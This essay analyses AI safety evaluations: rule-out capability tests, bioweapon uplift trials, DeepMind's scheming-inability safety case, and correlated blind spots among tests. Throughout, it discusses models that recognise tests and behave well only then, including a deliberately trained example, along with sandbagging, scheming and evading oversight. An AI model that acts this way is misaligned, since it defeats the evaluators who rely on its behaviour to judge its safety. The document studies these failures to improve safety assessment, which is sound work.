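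The conclusion is correct but doesn't establish how likely the unsafe models in that group are. Suppose an evaluator begins with a 20% estimate that a model is unsafe, and a quarter of that 20% comes from the possibility that it is unsafe but would behave perfectly in any test she could run. If her tests would catch every other unsafe model, a clean result lowers her estimate to about 5.9%. If that possibility made up only a hundredth of the 20%, her estimate would fall to about 0.25%. Santos-Grueiro agrees that behavioural tests are informative and objects only to treating them as proof.

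Santos-Grueiro showed that such models are possible by training a small open model, Llama 3.2 3B, to comply perfectly when there were explicit signs of an evaluation and to behave differently without them. This took only ordinary training on examples. The experiment doesn't show that such a model would develop by accident.

The premise that models can recognise tests is realistic. Kumari reports that Anthropic thinks its own models may do so more often than its researchers can detect. But a model that changes its behaviour in some tests is still far from behaving perfectly in all of them. Unless it recognises every test, each additional kind gives it another chance to make a mistake.

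Neither paper rules out learning about a model in other ways. Evaluators can examine its internal states, and developers can check the training data for examples that might have taught it a trigger. They can also monitor real use, where a model that behaves well only in tests would eventually misbehave, although it may have done some harm by then. And they can limit what the system is able to do, for example by giving it no means of sending money, so that a hidden trigger can't make it send any.

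## Ruling out a dangerous capability

To argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability, evaluators use a rule-out test, which should be easy enough that any model with the capability would pass. Failing it is then evidence that the model lacks the capability. Passing a rule-in test is evidence that a model has the capability, so the task should be so close to the real harm that only a dangerous model could do it.

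A single test can rarely both rule out a dangerous capability and confirm one. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model could help a novice make a weapon. She gives it a biology test that 99% of models with that capability would pass, as would 60% of models without it. A failure would lower her estimate to about 0.6%, so the test is excellent for ruling out the capability. It is poor for confirming it, because a pass would raise her estimate only to about 29%.

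Developers have mostly relied on rule-out tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 explains that rule-in tests are much harder to run because they typically involve uplift trials, which measure how much better people do with the model than without it.

### Designing the test

Test design starts with a threat model, because the help an AI model would have to provide depends on who is using it. Anthropic worked with two threat models for biology. In one, people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, rely on the AI model's help to obtain and use a biological weapon. In the other, a moderately resourced state programme uses it to design new weapons or speed up its work. If the AI model can't explain a standard laboratory technique, the first group might get stuck, but the state's scientists wouldn't need the explanation.

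Evaluators then list the steps that these people would have to complete and look for one that they couldn't complete without the model. If the model can't help with that step, the plan fails, however good the model is at everything else, so one such failure can be enough to rule out the danger. But the failure rules out very little if these people could instead buy a missing ingredient, hire a specialist or use a different method.

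A model that passes a test of every step may still be harmless, but evaluators can no longer use those tests to argue that it can't be dangerous. If a model succeeds 90% of the time at each of ten independent steps, it will get through all ten only about 35% of the time, and its user might still lack the materials, the money or the patience.

Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps people make a real weapon, so evaluators need a safe, measurable stand-in for each step, called a proxy task. These tasks need careful scoring. For example, SecureBio's test of DNA screening evasion checks whether a model can design DNA fragments that would both assemble correctly and get past the screening software. The models in Anthropic's 2025 card could do one or the other, but none did both. An evaluator who averaged separate scores for the two halves could have reported a high mark for a task that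 no model had completed.

On two long virology tasks, Anthropic counted a score below 50% as ruling out the novice threat and a score above 80% as ruling it in, and required more evaluation for anything in between. A model just below the lower threshold would have to improve its score by 60% to reach the upper one. That gap is the safety margin, and it has to cover measurement error and any improvement users might achieve after release.

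The last part of the design is elicitation. Anthropic gave its models search and specialist tools, refined the prompts after studying failures, and often tested versions without the training that makes a model refuse. It also tested several snapshots of each model from different points in training and based its capability assessment on the highest score any of them achieved. The more of this evaluators do, the harder it is to attribute a low score to their lack of effort.

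### The inability argument and its premises

A developer who uses these tests to argue that a model can't cause some harm relies on five premises:

- The harm requires a capability, C.
- A model with C would succeed at the proxy task.
- The evaluators' elicitation brought out the model's best performance.
- The model's score lies below the threshold, with a margin to spare.
- All of this stays true for as long as people use the model.

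If every premise is true, the conclusion follows, but evaluators are seldom certain of any of them. Suppose that for a dangerous model, each of the first three premises has a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do. Such a model would then exceed the threshold about 73% of the time. If safe models never exceeded it, a score below the threshold would lower the estimated chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 6%. If the chance of adequate elicitation were 50% instead, the estimate would fall only to about 13%.

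In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that regulators should make developers state such premises and justify them to outside experts, and that development should halt if the justification falls short. This rule is demanding, but even a developer who rejects it would learn something from writing the premises down, because each can fail in a different way.

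Evaluators may be wrong that the harm requires C, since they can only consider the routes to harm they have thought of. Barnett and Thiergart accept that experts might be able to find every route a malicious person would find, though this gets harder if that person works for a well-funded state. They see no way to justify the premise for a model acting on its own, which might find a route that no human would. The premise is therefore best supported when the threat is an amateur who wants to misuse the model.

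A model might also fail the proxy task for reasons that wouldn't matter in real life, such as an awkward answer format or the lack of a human partner to correct its mistakes. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that results on proxy tasks don't always predict real outcomes, especially when people and AI systems work together. It proposes measuring how similar tasks are, and requiring a proxy to predict results well on tasks within a set range of similarity before researchers extend its findings to less similar ones. It suggests requiring an R² above 0.25, meaning the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in results.

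This would improve on guesswork, but it could leave almost three quarters of the variation unexplained, and nobody can check the prediction on the dangerous task itself. A better defence is to choose a proxy that is an easier version of a step the dangerous task requires. If a model can't work out how to grow a harmless virus, it probably can't work out how to grow a lethal one that needs the same techniques. The similarity between the two tasks still needs defending.

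The most serious dispute is about elicitation. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities, but never upper bounds. When a model fails a task, either it lacks the ability or the evaluators haven't found the right way to elicit it, and there is no principled way to tell which.

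Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, an early OpenAI model, which exploited 5% of a certain kind of software flaw in one benchmark. Another team then gave the same model a better scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work. With this scaffold, the model exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt and all of them with several attempts. No ordinary safety margin would cover a fourteenfold improvement. Similar surprises still happen. In 2026, Anthropic reported that an experimental scaffold more than doubled Claude Opus 4.6's performance on one of its automated tests.

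Barnett and Thiergart are right that a failed attempt can't prove inability, because nobody can try every possible prompt, tool and training method. They also say that failure to elicit a capability isn't, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it, but that depends on how hard the evaluators tried and how much people have improved on similar scores in the past. A developer could retest its old models each year with the latest scaffolds and record the gains. If scores had almost never risen by more than half, a new model that scored a third of the danger level would probably stay below it. Such a record would support a probable upper bound, which is enough for a decision based on an acceptable level of risk. It would be weaker evidence about a new kind of model, or one that deliberately underperformed.

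They also concede that, to rule out misuse, evaluators don't have to find everything a model could do, only everything attackers could get it to do. Evaluators can have an advantage here, because they can use a model without safety training or train it further for the dangerous task, while the public has only monitored access. That advantage disappears if someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or the developer publishes them. It also doesn't help with a model that acts on its own, since the model might use abilities that no evaluator knew how to bring out.

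The premise relies on a score that may come from a handful of people or attempts, and the software that produces it may contain mistakes. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the infrastructure for its own evaluations, and acknowledged that a misaligned model could exploit such a role. It didn't consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. Small samples are easier to deal with, because evaluators can require the top of the score's plausible range, not just the average, to be below the threshold. A small trial then makes it harder to rule the danger out.

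Even a sound result can go out of date as users build better tools, developers add memory and other features, and someone finds a better way to prompt the model. A company that runs the model on its own computers can retest it and restrict access if the result changes. Once it publishes the weights, it can't take them back, so its safety margin has to cover everything people might do with the model for years.

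Developers sometimes extend the argument to models they haven't built yet. They test for precursor capabilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and assume they will have time to react. Barnett and Thiergart object that the two could appear together, for instance if both depend on some third ability. Frequent testing shortens the time a dangerous capability could go unnoticed, but it can't guarantee a warning before one appears.

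### Why Anthropic couldn't rule out the danger from Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without having established whether the model could significantly help novices make biological weapons. Tests had given mixed results, so the company deployed it with the stronger safeguards and security of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under the lower ASL-2 standard.

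The result closest to its threshold came from an uplift trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People without a model scored 25% on average, and people with Opus 4 scored 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that an uplift of five times or more would add significant risk.

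| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in writing a plan | Acceptable up to 2.8 times; significant extra risk from 5 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| First long virology task | Ruled out below 50%; ruled in above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Second long virology task | Ruled out below 50%; ruled in above 80% | 72% | 63.5% |
| Questions about biological weapons | At least as good as experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
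| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Evading DNA screening | A working design that evades several screening methods | Not reached | Not reached |

On the averages alone, Opus 4 would have passed narrowly, with an uplift of 2.53 against a threshold of 2.8. The control group averaged 25%, so the Opus 4 group would have reached the threshold with an average of 70%, and it scored 63%. The card gives both averages as plus or minus 13 points. Even if those figures describe only the spread between individuals, which is the most favourable reading, the uplift could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 1.7 to 3.6. Anthropic was right to conclude that the result was too close to the threshold to rule out the need for ASL-3.

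Another flaw was that the trial could not have shown the fivefold uplift at which Anthropic expected significant extra risk. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone in the other group would have produced only a fourfold uplift. When the control group does well, evaluators need to state the danger level in some other way, such as the share of people who produce a workable plan.

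These results did not show that Opus 4 was dangerous. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, and writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out in a laboratory. Anthropic called such trials substantially weaker proxies for real situations and said it had kept a similar threshold to be conservative. It added the safeguards because it had not shown that the model was below the danger level, an approach that puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the model is safe.

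The decision about Sonnet 4 is harder to derive from the stated thresholds. Both of its virology scores were above 50%, in the range where Anthropic required more evaluation, and it had beaten the experts on virology questions with images. Anthropic judged that the model didn't need ASL-3, partly because Deloitte's experts found it clearly weaker than Opus 4 and similar to an earlier model. The uplift trial supported this, but it used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable. The conclusion may well have been correct, but it depended on Anthropic's judgement of all the evidence, not on the formal thresholds alone.

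### A trial in a real laboratory

Laboratory work requires manual skills that a written plan leaves out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether models also help with these skills. It involved 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 76 could use only the internet, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease.

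The trial mainly measured how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with the models (5.2%) did so, compared with five without them (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded, this is only weak evidence that the models gave no uplift. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut people's chances by three quarters or more than doubled them.

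Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the rates they actually saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so a null result was quite likely even if the models helped that much. Someone who had thought there was a 20% chance that the models doubled the odds would lower that estimate to about 14% after a null result. The trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, so a 20% estimate for an effect of that size would fall to about 7%. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling would have required more than 300 people in each group.

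The other results suggest the models helped a little. With a model, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% without one, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further, with more of them completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks, they estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

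The upper limit of 2.62 is below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, but this doesn't rule out the danger. Anthropic's figure compares scores for written plans, while the 2.62 figure compares people's chances of finishing a laboratory task, and the same ratio needn't mean the same risk in both. The participants also made limited use of the models. They had only four hours of training on them, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

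Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The trial is directly relevant to the threat from novices because it shows how much mid-2025 models helped inexperienced people, but a determined person could practise for longer or use newer models with better tools. The trial also shows that a model can pass tests without being very useful in practice. The models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, yet they often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and novices may not have known enough to notice.

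### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

The inability argument can also cover what a model might do on its own. In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. According to DeepMind, a model would need two capabilities to do this. It would have to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to evade oversight, and it would need at least basic situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and how people are using and monitoring it. DeepMind therefore only had to show that the model lacked one of them.

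*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that spent about four person-months looking for weaknesses in that safety case. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and careful tests, but concluded that the case fell well short of what a decision to deploy a potentially dangerous system would require.

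DeepMind had reasoned that severe harm takes exceptional stealth, because ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing serious damage. The reviewers disputed this, citing two accidents in which a harmful change got past normal controls without anyone hiding it. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty software sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes.

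The CrowdStrike example is the better of the two, because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. DeepMind could answer that its concern was deliberate sabotage, and that a rare accident doesn't show how easily someone could cause the same damage on purpose. But a misaligned model with access to a similar update system might need to get only one harmful change past review. Whether it could depends on what access it has and who checks its work, and the published case didn't describe either in enough detail.

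Barrett and colleagues found moderate support in the test results for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't reliably show top-level stealth or situational awareness on DeepMind's own tasks. They found weak support for the claim that it lacked these capabilities in actual use. The tests of situational awareness covered a narrow range of behaviour, the deployed system's tools and memory might make it more capable than the tested model, and DeepMind hadn't shown that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming. They didn't put numbers on these judgements because they considered the necessary probabilities too subjective.

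The case was also vague about where and for how long it applied. It covered "internal deployment", which could mean a small research team or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees and control over products such as Android and Search. The case relied on the model lacking certain abilities, but DeepMind would be working to improve some of them because they also make a model more useful. The reviewers wanted the case to specify what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

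Some of these criticisms depend on what the document was for. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to make a decision or published it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for decisions. It was useful as research, because outsiders could find the weak premises only after DeepMind had written them down.

A later safety case builds on DeepMind's. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) notes that both inability claims rely on the same proxy-task method, so a flaw in that method could undermine both. It also reports that the human baselines were noisy and that the comparison reversed on two of five tasks. Many of the listed objections would defeat an argument based on inability alone. The new case withstands them because it relies mainly on control mechanisms and other safeguards, and it finds strong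 reasons to remove the inability argument altogether.

### When models began to pass the tests

A rule-out test provides evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability only if the model fails it. As models improve, even safe ones start to pass, and the test no longer provides that evidence. Researchers call such a test saturated. By February 2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 crossed the rule-out thresholds on all six of Anthropic's short computational biology tasks, the first Claude model to do so. It also solved close to 100% of the problems in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, when allowed 30 attempts at each.

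The same thing happened with automated AI research. Anthropic's policy set a threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely for the company. Anthropic could have ruled this out if Opus 4.6 had scored low enough on benchmarks, but the model roughly reached the cutoff scores. Anthropic still concluded that the model fell short of the threshold, based mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. It stated that none of those employees believed the model could do the whole job.

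In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz thought that releasing the model under ASL-3 was the right decision but that the process for reaching it had broken down. He added that every other developer's process was worse.

METR, an organisation that measures how well AI models work on their own, examined the survey. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a less than 50% chance. An employee who believed the chance was 40% would have chosen the same answer as one who believed it was zero, so sixteen such answers couldn't show that the risk was very low.

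Five of the 16 employees had first given a higher answer. After Anthropic asked them to clarify, four gave the lowest answer and one never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but pointed out that contacting only the people with worrying answers could bias the result. Anthropic also told employees in the survey that it would use the results to help decide whether to rule out the threshold, and asked about capabilities that "we don't expect to see".

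METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of catastrophe from this model automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the absence of any credible report, after months of use, that Opus 4.6 had automated a whole field of research. This is good evidence, but the months of use came after Anthropic released the model, so they couldn't have justified the release.

The threshold for a survey matters as much as its wording. For the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, it was enough that a majority of employees thought the model couldn't automate a junior researcher's job and a majority thought it made them less than three times as productive. A model could meet that standard even if a quarter of the people who knew it best believed it could already do the job. A minority that large should worry a developer, because those employees may have found a better way to use the model. When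 trying to rule out a capability, a developer can learn more from the reasons behind the most worrying answers than from the majority view.

A majority rule could miss the views of a few employees, such as those who assessed Anthropic's next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the model's evaluations, one of 18 employees thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold.

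Thresholds can also change between models. In one trial, biology experts used a model to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic had treated an average below 4.5 as an important warning sign. With Opus 4.6, it lowered the figure to 1.8 after consulting experts, because it thought this better reflected the obstacles people would meet in a real laboratory. The change did not affect the result for Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 failures. But *Section 2* gives an average of 4.3 for Mythos Preview, which is below the old threshold and well above the new one. The new threshold may be more accurate, but a developer who loosens a threshold as models approach it has to give outsiders a good reason to trust the new one.

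Since a new policy took effect in February 2026, Anthropic has relied less on yes-or-no thresholds to decide which safeguards a model needs. It still says whether a model has crossed the thresholds, but it gives more weight to an overall judgement of risk that takes the safeguards into account. Mythos Preview was the first model it assessed this way. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether the model could significantly help novices make known biological weapons, so it applied strong safeguards and judged the remaining risk very low but not negligible. It concluded that weaknesses in scientific reasoning and strategic judgement kept the model below the higher threshold, which covers helping skilled teams make new kinds of weapon.

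With this approach, a developer doesn't have to settle an unanswerable question about capability if its safeguards would be adequate either way. But outsiders can't easily tell what result would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic acknowledged that its judgements about capability increasingly depended on subjective evidence, such as employees' impressions. It also acknowledged discovering oversights late in testing that could have led it to underestimate the model.

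Anthropic has also judged some newer models by comparison. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model doesn't advance beyond the abilities of the company's most capable one, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 makes a similar comparison. If the stronger model poses an acceptable risk, a weaker one with the same safeguards and users should too. Evaluators then don't have to rule out every danger again, but any mistake about the stronger model carries over to the weaker one. The argument also depends on both models being available to similar users. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a small number of partners, so a low risk under those conditions wouldn't show that an equally capable model was safe to release to everyone.

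Anthropic limited that release because of Mythos Preview's abilities in cybersecurity, the area where the inability argument has become hardest to make. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. In September 2026, Anthropic described Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as its strongest models yet in this area and reported increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

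OpenAI had the same difficulty with GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026, the company said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity. This uncertainty was enough to stop OpenAI from basing its safety argument on what the model couldn't do, even though it didn't show that the model had reached that level. OpenAI later rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical.

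## How several clean results add up

Passing three tests is much better evidence than passing one if the tests miss unsafe models independently. In the earlier example, an evaluator gave a model a 20% chance of being unsafe and used a test that every safe model and 20% of unsafe ones would pass. One clean result lowered her estimate to 4.8%. With three independent tests of the same quality, she can multiply the likelihood ratios:

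1/4 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 1/500

The odds are now 1 to 500, so her estimate is about 0.2%.

For the calculation to hold, an unsafe model that has passed the first test must be no more likely than any other unsafe model to pass the second. Clean results tend to occur together anyway, because safe models pass everything, but this doesn't affect the calculation.

Suppose instead that one unsafe model in ten passes every test of this kind, perhaps because it recognises tests and behaves well in them. The other unsafe models still have a 20% chance of passing each test. Of 1,000 models, 200 are unsafe, and 20 of those will never fail. Only one or two of the other 180 will pass three tests.

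| Clean results | Estimate if tests miss independently | Estimate if one unsafe model in ten passes every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 6.5% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| 10 | About 1 in 39 million | 2.4% |

The second estimate cannot fall below about 2.4%, because 20 unsafe models will always remain among the 820 that pass. After three tests, an evaluator who wrongly assumed independence would understate the risk by a factor of 13.

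Test results can fail to be independent even if every unsafe model can be caught. Suppose half of the unsafe models have a 5% chance of passing each test and the other half have a 35% chance. The average is still 20%, but most of the unsafe models that pass the first test are the kind that is harder to catch, so about 31% of them also pass the second. After three clean results, the evaluator would put the chance that the model is unsafe at about 0.5% instead of 0.2%. Real models probably vary in this way, as the models in AuditBench did.

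### Programs that failed together

Software engineers have tried to make systems more reliable through N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the versions vote on each answer. The expected benefits depend on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

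Knight and Leveson gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss it with each other. The program had to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each student so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from every version. They then ran all the versions on the same million inputs and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

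Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 127 expected if failures were independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them too, although it failed on fewer than one input in 1,000 overall.

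The likely reason is that some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. The students gave similar answers when asked what they had found most difficult, and about half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, more than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways.

A shared mistake doesn't always cause shared failures, though. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer when a computer works with limited precision. This mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but two or more of them failed on the same input only eight times. Listing what two tests have in common therefore isn't enough to determine how much they overlap.

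Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one small program and might not extend to others. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described it inaccurately.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI models in place of students. Twenty-three models from several developers each wrote the program in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the initial 200 tests. Two or more failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Using a different coding agent often made no difference. When programs from different agents both failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs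 in 87 of the 158 pairs. The most common mistake was to use the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues calculated how every possible group of three programs would have performed by majority vote. The groups averaged 131 failures per million inputs, compared with 387 for a single program. However, if programs with the same failure rates had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once per million inputs.

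A test that misses an unsafe model is like a program that fails on a difficult input. These experiments show that separate teams can easily make the same mistakes without copying each other, though evaluators can't use them to determine how much AI tests overlap.

### What a second line of argument adds

Safety engineers often support a claim with two separate arguments, called legs, so that one might hold if the other is flawed. Bloomfield and Littlewood, in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, relate this to the advice not to put all your eggs in one basket. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, calculated how much a second leg helps.

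One example is a safety system that is supposed to fail less than once in every 1,000 times it is needed. The first leg of the argument for its safety is 4,602 tests in a row without a failure. This leg relies on an oracle, which is whatever decides if each output was correct. The second leg is formal verification, which uses logic to check the program against its specification, so it relies on the specification being right. Someone who misunderstands what the system should do may get both the specification and the oracle wrong, so both legs can fail together.

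In one case, an expert who relied on either leg alone would have a doubt (the probability that the claim is false) of about 12%. With both legs, her doubt would be 4.5%. This case is unusually favourable, because she thinks there is a 35% chance that the specification is wrong and a 50% chance that the oracle is, but only a 10% chance that both are. If the two were independent, the chance that both are wrong would be 17.5%, and the same formulas would give a doubt of about 7%. If that chance were 25%, her doubt would be about 9%, so the second leg would reduce it much less.

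In another case, the specification and the oracle each have a 20% chance of being wrong, and there is a 10% chance that both are wrong, compared with 4% if the errors were independent. Verification alone leaves a doubt of 12%, testing alone 7.4%, and the two together 6.2%. An engineer who had already tested this system would gain little from verifying it too.

Adding a second kind of evidence can even lower confidence. In an example from Littlewood and Wright, an expert starts out 80% confident in the claim. Verification alone would raise this to 96.6% and testing alone to 99.96%, but the two together would raise it to only 96.7%. She had given the program only about a 1% chance of being perfect, so when verification finds nothing wrong, she starts to suspect the specification. The probability that the specification is wrong rises from about 0.04% to 3.7%. If it is wrong, the oracle used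 to judge the test results probably is too, which would make the clean test record very weak evidence.

A long clean record can itself be suspicious. In one example, 17,921 tests without a failure lower an expert's confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%. She had expected about seven failures even if the specification was correct, so the perfect record suggests that the oracle is missing them. An AI evaluator should be equally suspicious of a perfect score on a test where even good models usually fail a few items.

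Littlewood and Wright found these strange cases by searching for numbers that would produce them, and they don't claim that real experts hold such beliefs. Their model also assumes that a program always passes verification against a wrong specification. Still, the cases show that an expert can't work out the value of a second leg without considering how both legs might fail together.

### Shared blind spots in AI tests

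AI evaluators can run dozens of tests that all miss the same fault because of a shared cause. The most worrying cause is probably evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, which could by itself make tests of honesty, obedience and respect for security rules all come out clean.

Kaur explains why more tests may not help. Suppose a model that realises it is being tested chooses one strategy and follows it in every test. The results can then reveal its strategy, but nothing about its safety beyond what the strategy reveals. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory which implies that reprocessing data cannot recover information that has already been lost. If every safe model and one in ten unsafe models choose to behave well, even perfect knowledge of the strategy gives a likelihood ratio of 0.1, which leads to the 2.4%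 limit in the table.

This bottleneck argument applies fully only if the model always recognises tests and responds to them all in the same way. If it misses some of them, or if its behaviour depends on the test's apparent purpose, different tests can still provide separate evidence. Kaur offers the argument as a reason to doubt that more tests would help, not as a measurement of how real models behave.

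Many tests also rely on the same AI model to grade the answers. If this grader misses a certain kind of lie, every test that uses it will miss that lie. Extra tests then give the tested model more chances to misbehave without making it more likely to be caught. Evaluators can have people or a second model regrade a sample of the answers, although Ron and colleagues' results show that models from different developers can make the same mistakes.

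Tests built from the same prompt templates can also miss the same failures. Kaur describes AdvBench and HarmBench as partly redundant, but the evidence for this is mixed. On Kaur's distance measures, the two sets differ from each other about as much as they differ from ordinary conversations.

All the tests may rely on the same assumptions about how harm would happen. If a developer believes that only an expert could misuse its model in a certain way, it may never test whether the model helps novices do so. Hiring an outside evaluator won't fix this if the developer supplies the threat model and decides what access the evaluator gets.

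Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware engineers study how backup components could fail together and change the design to prevent it, rather than relying on chance to make them fail differently. AI evaluators could do the same by giving two tests different graders, prompts and authors, and by choosing the second test to catch faults that the first is likely to miss.

Evaluators can also measure how much two tests' misses overlap by running both tests on the same positive controls, which are models known to be faulty. Suppose each test misses four out of 20. If the misses were independent, the combined miss rate would be 4%, or less than one model on average. If both tests miss the same three models, the rate is 15%. Two clean results would then lower a 20% estimate that a model is faulty to about 3.6%, not 1%.

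Demonstrating a very low combined miss rate takes many faulty models. If three tests each miss 20% of unsafe models and their misses are independent, all three would miss the same model only 0.8% of the time. By the rule of three, evaluators would need to test about 375 faulty models, and catch each one with at least one test, to show that the combined miss rate is no higher than 0.8%. AuditBench has 56 models, so the same result there could only show that the rate is below about 5%. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* describes a more extreme version of this problem in aircraft software, where the required failure rates are so low that no experiment could justify assuming independence.

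### Do different kinds of evidence fail for different reasons?

Evaluators could try to avoid shared blind spots by combining behavioural tests with evidence from a model's internal states and from real use. Each kind of evidence has its own weaknesses. A model can behave well only in tests, a probe of its internal states can miss a kind of deception the probe wasn't trained on, and a monitoring system can miss rare or unreported harms.

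Different safety checks can fail together. If a model recognises a staged test and therefore decides not to lie, a probe for lies will detect nothing during that test. Similarly, if a developer uses the same AI model to grade tests and monitor real conversations, both checks will miss any fault that model can't recognise. Developers also have little evidence from real use when they first decide whether to release a model.

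The UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging games provide some evidence that methods can make up for each other's weaknesses. Both sandbagging models escaped some methods but were flagged by others. This result is encouraging, but with only two such models and many false alarms, it is far from enough to treat the methods as independent.

In AuditBench, tools that read or changed a model's internal states helped most with the models whose implanted faults were already easiest to find. If natural faults follow the same pattern, adding internal evidence to behavioural tests would help least with the faults that are hardest to find.

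To find out how far two kinds of evidence overlap, evaluators need to know how often one catches a fault that the other missed. When a probe detects 70% of deceptive models but only 20% of those that pass behavioural tests, its sensitivity for a model that has already passed is 20%. If the probability of deception after the behavioural tests is 4.8% and the probe raises no false alarms, a clean reading would lower it to about 3.8%. An evaluator who used the 70% figure would wrongly put it at about 1.5%.

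### One danger or several

Multiplying likelihood ratios makes sense only when the tests are for the same danger. Three independent clean results on help with biological weapons strengthen each other, but they are little evidence of whether the model might sabotage its developer.

Suppose that after testing, an evaluator puts the chance of an unacceptable danger at 0.2% for biology, 0.2% for cybersecurity and 10% for sabotage. The model is unsafe if even one of these dangers is real, so the chance that it is unsafe is between 10%, the largest of the three, and 10.4%, their sum. Their average, about 3.5%, would make the model look safer than it is. Further clean results in biology and cybersecurity would barely lower the overall risk, so the evaluator should spend her remaining time on sabotage.

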